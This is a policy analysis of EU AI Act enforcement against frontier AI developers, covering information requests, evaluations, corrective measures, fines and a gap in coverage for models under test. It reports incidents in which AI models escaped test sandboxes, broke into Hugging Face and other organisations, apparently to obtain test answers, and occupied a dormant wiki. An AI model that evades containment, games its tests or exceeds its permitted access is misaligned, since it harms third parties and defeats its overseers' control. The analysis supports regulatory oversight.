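On 9 October the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was investigating the two companies. These reports suggest a new round of requests in October, but Virkkunen's statements don't clearly support that.

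Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as saying at a summit in Dublin that week that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These were the subjects of the August letters. The article also cites Euronews' report that the AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. That reason could also apply to the August letters, since both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of July.

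Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the advice of the scientific panel, whose members Virkkunen had called to a meeting on 9 October. If that is right, at least one request was new.

In November Virkkunen gave four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon her own account of the requests. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she described a first round to all the main companies after the powers began, then specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. Neither that article nor ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, which covers the same meeting, mentions a round in October. The October reports most likely concerned the August letters. A separate October request remains possible, but two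 rounds is the more careful count.

"Investigation" was also too strong a word for the August requests. AFP called them a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and the procedural rules let the Commission use its powers before it opens proceedings. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, which implies that it had not yet done so.

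The November questions were much narrower than the August ones. Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had corrected their practices. A Commission spokesperson specified changes in risk assessment, security and safety, according to Uuk. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question concerns future models as well as past incidents. A company that had never measured the problem would have to start measuring it or admit that it had not.

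By then all the companies had answered the AI Office's first round of requests, and the Office was analysing their answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents to it, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

Her remark is mild evidence that the duty to report incidents was not yet working well. If it were working well, the Commission would usually hear of an incident before newspapers reported it. But a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and the companies may not accept that the duty covers tests.

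### What makes a request informative

A broad questionnaire mainly shows that the AI Office is working through its list of providers. A specific question is better evidence that the rules bind developers, because it takes some knowledge to write and is harder to answer with existing documents. The November questions were specific, but the break-ins were front-page news, and even a regulator with little influence over developers would probably have asked about them.

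The questions about external evaluation might be more revealing. In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, and a company that has not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, could reject her reading. If the AI Office insisted on outside testing and such a company then hired outside evaluators for the first time, the incidents alone would not explain that decision well.

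Under Article 91, a letter requesting information is already compulsory. A formal decision compelling a developer to act would normally be stronger evidence than a letter, because it takes a regulator more work and the company can challenge it in court, but that evidence would have to come from another power. The closest example is a decision requiring a developer to give the Commission access to a model.

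Follow-up from the AI Office is informative when it shows that the office has checked a company's answer. The November questions don't quite show this, because the AI Office sent them while it was still analysing the August answers, and they seem to have arisen from incomplete incident reports. It would be stronger evidence if the AI Office told a company that its August answer conflicted with other information. To get such information, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and it has a new lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. Critics don't think this is enough. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups ask EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

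A change of practice that begins after a request is the strongest sign that the rules bind a developer. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their practices after the incidents, and a truthful answer would consist largely of steps they took before 6 November, which can't be an effect of the November questions. The questions could have prompted later changes, such as a new monitoring system that a company began planning in December.

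If OpenAI and Anthropic tighten their controls more than Google DeepMind and Meta do, that would be only weak evidence that the November questions worked. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but neither is known to have received the questions. The Commission presumably chose the two companies whose incidents worried it most, and those companies had the most reason to tighten their controls even without the questions.

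The copyright requests allow a better comparison because their result is public. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major developers as slow to publish their training summaries. The AI Office then wrote to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its dialogues. If those companies publish within months, and companies that were in dialogue but also lacked a summary do not, the letters were probably the cause. That would show that a letter can get a company to publish a document, which is not enough to count as the rules binding it.

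### Four outcomes by the end of 2027

After the first requests and the follow-up questions, the reader who began at 40% is at about 46%. What happens next to those questions could raise or lower that estimate, and the table divides the possibilities into four outcomes. If more than one occurs, only the lowest row that applies counts. All the probabilities are assumed.

| Outcome by 31 December 2027 | Probability if the rules bind | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 46% |
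|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: no further formal step, and no change that anyone links to the questions | 45% | 68% | 0.66 | 36% |
| Voluntary change: a developer alters a test, safeguard or release, and it or the Commission credits the questions | 30% | 15% | 2.0 | 63% |
| Compelled follow-up: the Commission pursues the same matters by formal decision | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 53% |
| Penalty for a bad answer | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 68% |

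Silence is the most likely outcome in both columns. The answers are confidential, and the AI Office might never mention them again, either because it finds them satisfactory or because it lacks the staff to pursue them. The limitation period runs well past 2027, so silence would not prove that the Commission had dropped the matter. Lowering the estimate by ten points seems about right. Silence overlaps heavily with the absence of a corrective measure, so a reader who has already lowered the estimate for one should lower it very little for the other.

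A voluntary change would be stronger evidence than the word "voluntary" suggests, if the AI Office's questions really prompted it. The 15% in the second column allows for a company that credits the AI Office with something it had planned anyway, and for a Commission eager to claim a success. Details would help rule out these explanations. An announcement that a developer had given outside evaluators longer access, with the old and new periods and the date of the decision, would justify a ratio well above 2, while a general statement that constructive talks with Brussels had strengthened the company's safety work would justify one close to 1.

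A compelled follow-up would show that the AI Office was dissatisfied and willing to say so formally. It would show little about the developer, which could hand over everything the Commission demanded and go on testing its models as before. The AI Office has its own reasons to compel a response, including pressure from the groups behind the open letter, who want it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fine developers and remove models from the market. The ratio is therefore low, and most of the evidence would come from what the developer did next.

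Penalising a company for a bad answer has some precedent in another area of EU law. Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the shopping platform Temu failed to comply with several requests for information, potentially obstructing an investigation. The Commission is evidently prepared to treat poor answers as an offence in themselves. Such a fine against a frontier developer would punish its reporting without changing its models. But every other developer would learn that the AI Office checks the answers it receives, which would make the threat of later fines more credible.

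The penalty row is the most sensitive to the assumed figures because both of its probabilities are small. If the chance of a penalty when the rules do not bind were 4% instead of 2%, the ratio would fall to 1.25 and the belief that the rules bind would reach only 52%.

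## Model evaluations, corrective measures and fines: what could follow and how soon

A developer can answer a request for information without changing its models. The later steps in the AI Act, from testing a model to fining its developer, can have more serious consequences for the developer. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced none of these later steps against a model provider.

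### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the Scientific Panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It places no duty on the provider, which might not know about it.

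A European Commission regulation of March 2025 requires a simple majority of the panel for an alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 members are in office. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert without acting. The office can delay the start of those two weeks by asking for more information.

The public might never see an alert. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish members' declarations of interest and most of the panel's opinions, but doesn't list alerts among the items to publish. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November 2026, records a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI systems, but mentions no alert.

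The lack of a public alert is therefore almost no evidence either way. A leaked alert that the AI Office had closed without action would be stronger evidence, because at least 31 specialists would have judged a risk concrete enough to report and the Office would have declined to pursue it.

### Evaluation by the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. It can check a provider's compliance when the answers to a request for information are insufficient, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the November questions leave gaps, the AI Office could use the first ground. The second doesn't require suspicion that the company broke a rule.

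The provider must then give access to the model. The European Commission set out the details in its procedural rules for model providers, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's decision must specify the kind of access and the deadline. Access can cover:

- the model's source code and weights;
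- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while someone is using the model;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This would make it harder for the provider to learn which tests its model faces and prepare for them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider, or with another provider, during at least the previous 12 months. That could narrow the choice considerably, since the people with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it by working for the developers.

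According to Mondaq, the Commission's powers to inspect premises and interview people cover certain AI systems but not models. For evidence about a model, the Commission has to rely on the provider to give it access to the right version, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

US law could also hinder model evaluations. AFP reported in October, in The New Indian Express, that the EU had needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders. An anonymous EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again. A company caught between a US order and a Commission decision could argue that its failure to give access was not punishable because it was neither intentional nor negligent. The report doesn't describe the Mythos test as an Article 92 evaluation, so it isn't evidence that the AI Office has used that power.

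Neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules require the Commission to announce an evaluation. Its practice under the Digital Services Act (DSA) suggests that it would publish little of the evidence. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission applies a general presumption of nondisclosure to the evidence it collects in DSA cases.

Like any follow-up that a regulator compels, an evaluation would be better evidence about the regulator than about the developer, because the developer could keep selling the same model unchanged.

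### Corrective measures

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three sorts of measure where they are "necessary and appropriate". A provider may have to:

- comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
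- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Although the article speaks of requests, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

These triggers make it much easier for the Commission to order paperwork than safety changes. It can order a company to publish a missing training summary without testing anything, but it can order stronger safeguards for a model only after an evaluation. The first corrective measure could therefore easily be about copyright, and it would count as paperwork in judging whether the rules bind.

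During a structured dialogue, a developer can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding by decision and close the matter. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. This route suits both sides, since the company avoids a finding against it and the AI Office avoids a long case. But a developer could offer safeguards it had already planned, so commitments are convincing evidence only if they go beyond its existing policy.

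The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and they require only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

A developer might challenge an order for interim measures by arguing that the Commission gave itself this power in an implementing regulation. Articles 92 and 101 authorise that regulation to set out how evaluations and fine proceedings work, but neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. Until a court decides, interim measures are probably more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a routine tool.

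Users would notice a withdrawal or recall at once, but they might not notice an order to improve a test or restrict employees' access to the weights unless the Commission or the company announced it. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam expects orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. He compares this with the early enforcement of EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. His forecast fits the structure of Article 93, though the forecast covers AI systems as well as models, and Veeam is a software vendor.

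### The provider's right to be heard

Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on product checks. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to contest it. The company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the authority acts, but in an urgent case the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

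Proceedings that may end in a fine have stricter safeguards. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving these findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted documents under a confidentiality agreement, while the provider itself gets versions without other firms' business secrets.

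None of this happens in public, but the preliminary findings might become known. In cases under the DSA, the Commission usually announces them and says which practice it objects to. If a developer changed that practice soon afterwards, outsiders could easily check that the change came after the announcement, even if a fine followed much later or not at all.

### Fines and court review

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the European Commission four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules for models, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a corrective measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum for each is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission must consider how serious the offence was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under Article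 93 or a code of practice.

The maximum fine could depend on which company counts as the provider. Fabbri describes how the Commission addressed its DSA decision against X to X's EU company, two parent companies and Elon Musk personally. The Commission relied on competition cases that treat a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one economic unit. If it took the same approach to Google DeepMind, the maximum would be based on Alphabet's entire turnover.

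The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101. This power doesn't cover orders or decisions on access, so a court would review only whether those were lawful. Bringing a case doesn't automatically suspend a decision, but a company can ask a judge to suspend it.

A court challenge would be one of the easiest steps for outsiders to see, because the Court publishes its judgments and notices of new cases. A challenge would also suggest that the decision burdened the company. However, a judgment on a fine imposed in 2027 would almost certainly come after that year.

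### How long similar cases took

The procedural rules would allow the Commission to go from preliminary findings to a fine within weeks, but its cases under the DSA have taken much longer. Those cases are the closest comparison because the Commission also enforces the DSA against large, mostly foreign technology companies, and several of the cases concern how a company assessed its own risks.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time from opening |
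|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, verification badges and transparency | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| Meta, scam advertising | April 2024 | December 2026 | none yet | 31 months so far |
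| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | none | compulsory commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |

X received the first fine under the DSA after a two-year process, according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026). The Meta case has been slower. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and has issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can now examine the file and reply, so a fine is probably months away even if the Commission maintains its view.

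The TikTok Lite case moved quickly. TikTok had just launched a rewards programme in this version of its video app, giving users points for watching and liking videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the programme through interim measures. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made binding TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, without ever imposing a fine.

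The programme was new, separate from the main app and available in only two EU countries, so TikTok lost fairly little by giving it up quickly. A frontier developer would find it harder to withdraw its leading model, but it might give up a single risky feature just as quickly.

These durations make a fine against a frontier developer by the end of 2027 unlikely. That date is just under 17 months after the start of the Commission's powers, while the quickest DSA fine took nearly 19 months from the opening of proceedings. If the Commission opened a case in January 2027 and matched that pace, the fine would come in August 2028. At the pace of the X case, it would come in January 2029. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the enforcement powers for models on the market before August 2025 begin only in August 2027, leaving five months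 until the end of that year.

Preliminary findings could arrive before the end of 2027. They took seven months in the case against X and nine in the case against Temu, so a case opened in January 2027 could reach that stage between August and October. But at the pace of the AliExpress case, it would not reach it until April 2028.

A fine for ignoring a request or refusing access might be quicker than these examples, since the Commission would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. The AI Office can also learn from the earlier DSA cases. But nobody has yet litigated what Article 55 means by adequate security or state-of-the-art testing, and a developer would contest every such term.

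The Commission fined Temu for failing to assess its risks properly, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. It relied partly on test purchases by an independent organisation, in which a very high percentage of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety standards. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* reports that the Commission also faulted AliExpress for not realistically comparing the number of its moderators with their workload. The Commission could use the same reasoning against a developer whose safety team was too small for the number of models it released, and an Article 92 evaluation could provide evidence as the test purchases did in the Temu case.

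Complaints may play a smaller part under the AI Act than they did in the Temu case, where a May 2024 complaint from the consumer organisation BEUC helped to trigger the investigation. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so a consumer group can't use it to complain about a frontier model's safety. Companies that build on another firm's model have a separate channel, but they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

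A slow case can lose some of its effect when products change quickly. Temu responded to its fine by saying the decision concerned its 2024 risk assessment and did not reflect its current systems. A frontier developer fined in 2028 over a model from 2026 could say the same with more justification, because it might no longer sell that model. The fine could still influence how the developer handled its next model.

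The first EU fine against OpenAI may come under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rather than the AI Act. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit. If OpenAI changes how ChatGPT treats European users in 2027, the DSA will be a plausible cause. Headlines about an EU case against OpenAI also won't always concern the AI Act.

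### Staff and political will

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. AFP gave a total of about 125 in October. The combined size of the compliance and safety teams, 72 people, matters more than the total because the other teams probably do little enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants stricter enforcement, said only about 35 people were working on enforcement.

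With so few people, the AI Office could probably run only one or two demanding evaluations at a time while also reading Model Reports and the answers to its requests. Touzet wants the Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and new staff would need time to learn the work.

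The Scientific Panel can supply some of the missing expertise. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and several people who test frontier models for a living. But they serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. The panel can advise on an evaluation or lend experts to run one, but it can't replace permanent staff who know a company's systems and can work on a case until it is decided.

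Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the law correctly anticipated agents going out of control, but he criticises its enforcement. He told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks, and called for political backing and operational independence as well as resources. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin agreed that the AI Office needed far more people and technical expertise.

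Political backing is the harder of these to judge. The EU official who spoke anonymously to AFP admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. President Trump's threat after the Google fine gives it another reason to hesitate. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has proposed talks with the main frontier developers about the pace of AI development, and a formal case against one of them could complicate those talks.

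The Commission's handling of its first DSA fine also suggests caution. According to Alaphilippe, it announced the decision against X in a Friday afternoon press release, and neither its president nor Virkkunen presented it. The Commission did not publish the text of the decision, which became public only when a US House of Representatives committee released it. Asked why, the Commission said in part that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. It may be just as cautious with frontier developers, whose cooperation it needs even more.

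The Commission fined X and Google, opened a DSA investigation of X over its chatbot Grok in January 2026, and issued the preliminary findings against Meta in December, so its record doesn't suggest that it avoids American companies. The two largest DSA fines went to Chinese-owned shopping platforms, but three fines for different offences are too few to show a pattern. The evidence suggests that the Commission opens cases against powerful companies but takes a long time to finish them.

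Europe's dependence on American technology should deter the Commission from some steps more than others. A fine costs the developer money, but withdrawing a leading model would also disrupt European businesses that had built products on it. The Commission is therefore much more likely to fine a frontier developer than to remove its main model from the market, and even more likely to settle for commitments from the developer.

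The Commission tells critics that the rules are "fully fit for purpose". Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier cites the Act's safeguards, and the Commission says the rules already work because they have forced providers to hand over information. Regnier declined to give details. Providers have to hand over information when the Commission requests it, so this answer shows that the first step of enforcement works, but not whether any developer has changed a test, a safeguard or a release.

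The political situation may ease in 2027. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU sees an opening for global AI rules since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But the president still largely controls trade policy, and a weaker position in Congress could make him more likely to use it. Touzet thought the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027, so by her standard the AI Office has little time left to make a strong start.

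### What silence would show

If the AI Office takes no formal action, that can be evidence about the Office as well as about the developers. Suppose a determined regulator would start a formal case when the facts justified one, despite the work and the political consequences, while a timid regulator would usually find a reason not to. A reader who gives a 40% chance that the AI Office is determined can apply the update rule to each step the Office doesn't take. All the probabilities in this table are assumed.

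| Step that does not appear by 31 December 2027 | Chance of the step under a determined regulator | Chance under a timid one | Likelihood ratio of its absence | Belief that the regulator is determined, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine | 10% | 2% | 0.92 | 38% |
| An evaluation or formal investigation | 70% | 25% | 0.40 | 21% |

The chance of seeing no fine by the end of 2027 is 90% if the AI Office is determined to enforce the rules and 98% if it is not. Even a determined regulator would rarely finish a case in 17 months, so the absence of a fine would be very weak evidence of whether the AI Office is determined.

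The chance of seeing no evaluation or investigation by the end of 2027 is 30% if the AI Office is determined and 75% if it is timid. Opening a case takes far less time than finishing one, and the summer's incidents gave the AI Office plenty to investigate, so seeing neither step by then would be a fairly strong sign of timidity. Seeing either one would raise the probability that the AI Office is determined to 65%.

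Even a determined regulator may fail to make the rules bind, and developers might adapt even to a weak threat from a timid one. If the probability that the rules bind is 70% under a determined regulator and 20% under a timid one, the overall probability is 40%, as in the earlier examples. It falls to 39% if there is no fine, and to 31% if there is no evaluation or investigation. This lack of action overlaps with the lack of action already counted after the requests, so applying both reductions would count some of the same evidence twice.

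Continued silence would lower the probability that the regulator is determined mostly during 2027. If a determined regulator had a 15% chance of publicly taking such a step by early December 2026 and a timid one had a 5% chance, the silence so far lowers that probability only from 40% to 37%. If those chances reach 45% and 15% by the end of June 2027, silence until then lowers it to 30%.

These figures hold only if the public would hear of an evaluation, which is doubtful. If outsiders learned of only 60% of evaluations, the chance of seeing one would fall from 70% to 42% if the regulator is determined, and from 25% to 15% if it is not. If none were reported, the probability that the regulator is determined would then be 31% instead of 21%. The AI Office could remove much of this uncertainty, with little loss of confidentiality, by publishing the number of evaluations it carries out each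 year without naming the companies.

A staff shortage would have a similar effect. If even a determined AI Office had a 50% chance of starting an evaluation or investigation, seeing neither would again leave the belief at 31%. Developers may not care whether the regulator lacks staff or will, because either makes a penalty less likely. The difference matters for forecasts beyond 2027, because the AI Office can hire more evaluators within a year or two if its budget grows. If the EU funds the 38 extra posts and the AI Office still opens no case by the end of 2027, lack of staff will be a less convincing explanation.

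## Whether the rules reach models that cause harm during testing

The most obvious subject for the Commission's first case is a series of break-ins by AI models during testing. Several lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover testing before release. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to act on some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being instructed to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing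 whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models stole no customer data.

On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as The Indian Express reported. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar admission that Google made about a Gemini model on 18 September.

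Two earlier OpenAI incidents became public in September. In May, the company's agents had got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The site suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI says its agents carried out only harmless tasks there. Other OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, exchanging messages in roughly 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

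Only some of these models were on sale in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, was a released product available in Europe. The other, which OpenAI held chiefly responsible, was an unreleased internal research model. DW reports that GPT-5.6 was launched earlier in July, so its release was close to the break-in. Their exact order could matter in court, because the clearest duties for a model start with its release in the EU.

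Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic sells its Opus models commercially, but the tests dated back to April, and some may have taken place before Opus 4.7 was released. The status of Mythos 5 is less clear, because the American government tightly restricted the distribution of Mythos abroad, according to Boursorama.

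### What the Act excludes

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, part of the introduction explaining the Act's purpose, applies this exclusion to work on future products as well as to pure science. OpenAI would not lose the exclusion just because it hoped to sell the model it was testing.

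The next question is when a developer first makes a model available in the EU. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. If a model breaks into a company's server during testing, it is hard to argue that the developer has supplied the model to that company.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), which might help the Commission because the attack on Hugging Face happened in the real world. However, Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a simulated environment, so a court would have to stretch the definition to include accidents.

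The Commission relies more on a model's lifecycle. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its guidelines likewise treat everything from that run onwards as one model. The Act partly supports this reading. Article 52 can require a developer to notify the Commission before training ends, so at least one duty can apply before release. Article 55 also lists a model's development among the sources of risk that a provider must assess.

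A developer's lawyers could argue that Article 55 covers only models on the market. On that view, once a provider releases a model, it must consider how it developed that model, but it has no obligations under the article for a model it never releases. The guidelines aren't binding, so they can't settle this question.

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act is more useful to the Commission. It exempts purely internal uses of ordinary models but says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, it also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, and Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion in its definition of a general-purpose model. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

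The Code of Practice covers development more clearly than the Act does. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. According to Soares, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit suggested to her that regulators could check whether companies keep these commitments. That might work in a dialogue with a cooperative company. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the Commission could hardly fine a developer over a test that the Act excludes.

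### The Commission's reading

Commission officials have described the Act's reach inconsistently. Besides the lifecycle statement, the Commission told MLex in early September that internal use of a model, such as the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October, Punto Informatico quoted an official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the law could be enforced "starting from the testing phase" against a provider whose loss of control affected the internal market.

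The difference matters most for prevention. If the duties apply from pre-training, OpenAI had to secure its sandbox before the July test. If they begin only when a model escapes and affects the market, the Act could require a report and repairs after the escape, but it could not have required a stronger sandbox beforehand.

The escape theory also has less support in the text. No article makes the rules for models apply because of a model's effects. Article 2(1)(c) contains a similar rule for AI systems, covering foreign providers when people use a system's output in the EU, so the legislators evidently knew how to write such a rule but didn't write one for models.

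Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. He also mentioned that the EU's Product Liability Directive offers a defence to manufacturers who unwillingly lose control of a product. OpenAI could make a similar argument about an agent that escaped, though Gori questioned whether it should be enough for a company to say it hadn't wanted the escape.

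In the Hugging Face case the Commission has a simpler argument. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, Article 2(8) no longer excluded it, and OpenAI had to meet its Article 55 duties for that model even during a test. OpenAI might reply that the version it tested without safeguards was not the product it sold. But the Commission's guidelines treat versions from the same pre-training run as one model, and these two presumably came from the same run. This argument doesn't depend on a theory about escapes, but it wouldn't apply if every model in a future break-in were unreleased.

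### The lawyers' objection and the four MEPs

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, makes the clearest case that the rules did not reach the test. He argues that Article 2(8) excluded it because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, and that the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting apply only to providers of models on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. His argument is strong for the internal model, but it leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, probably reaches the better conclusion, that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one next time.

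Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, complained in September that the Act does "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They said this left people and businesses in Europe unprotected from dangerous experiments, according to Boursorama. Their description closely matches Article 2(8) for an unreleased model, but it is too broad for a model that a developer has released and continues to test. As the Parliament's lead negotiator, Benifei knows the text well, but the four were also calling for the liability rules that the EU had dropped, and a gap in the AI Act would strengthen their case.

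Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who also helped negotiate the Act, was more cautious. He told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exclusion were that broad, and that judging incidents case by case did not give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Uuk's point is a good reason for the EU to close any gap in the Act, but it is weaker evidence that the existing text has no gap.

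### What developers must report

Even if the Act covers an incident, the developer has to report it only if it is serious. The Act's definition, as given by DLA Piper (2025), is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
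- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in that steals no customer data might not meet this definition. The Code is wider because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It gives signatories a deadline for each kind of incident, counted from when the company becomes aware of it, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

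| Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Fortune (2026) attributes the two-day and 15-day deadlines to Article 55, but Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay". Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it has no fixed deadline for reporting.

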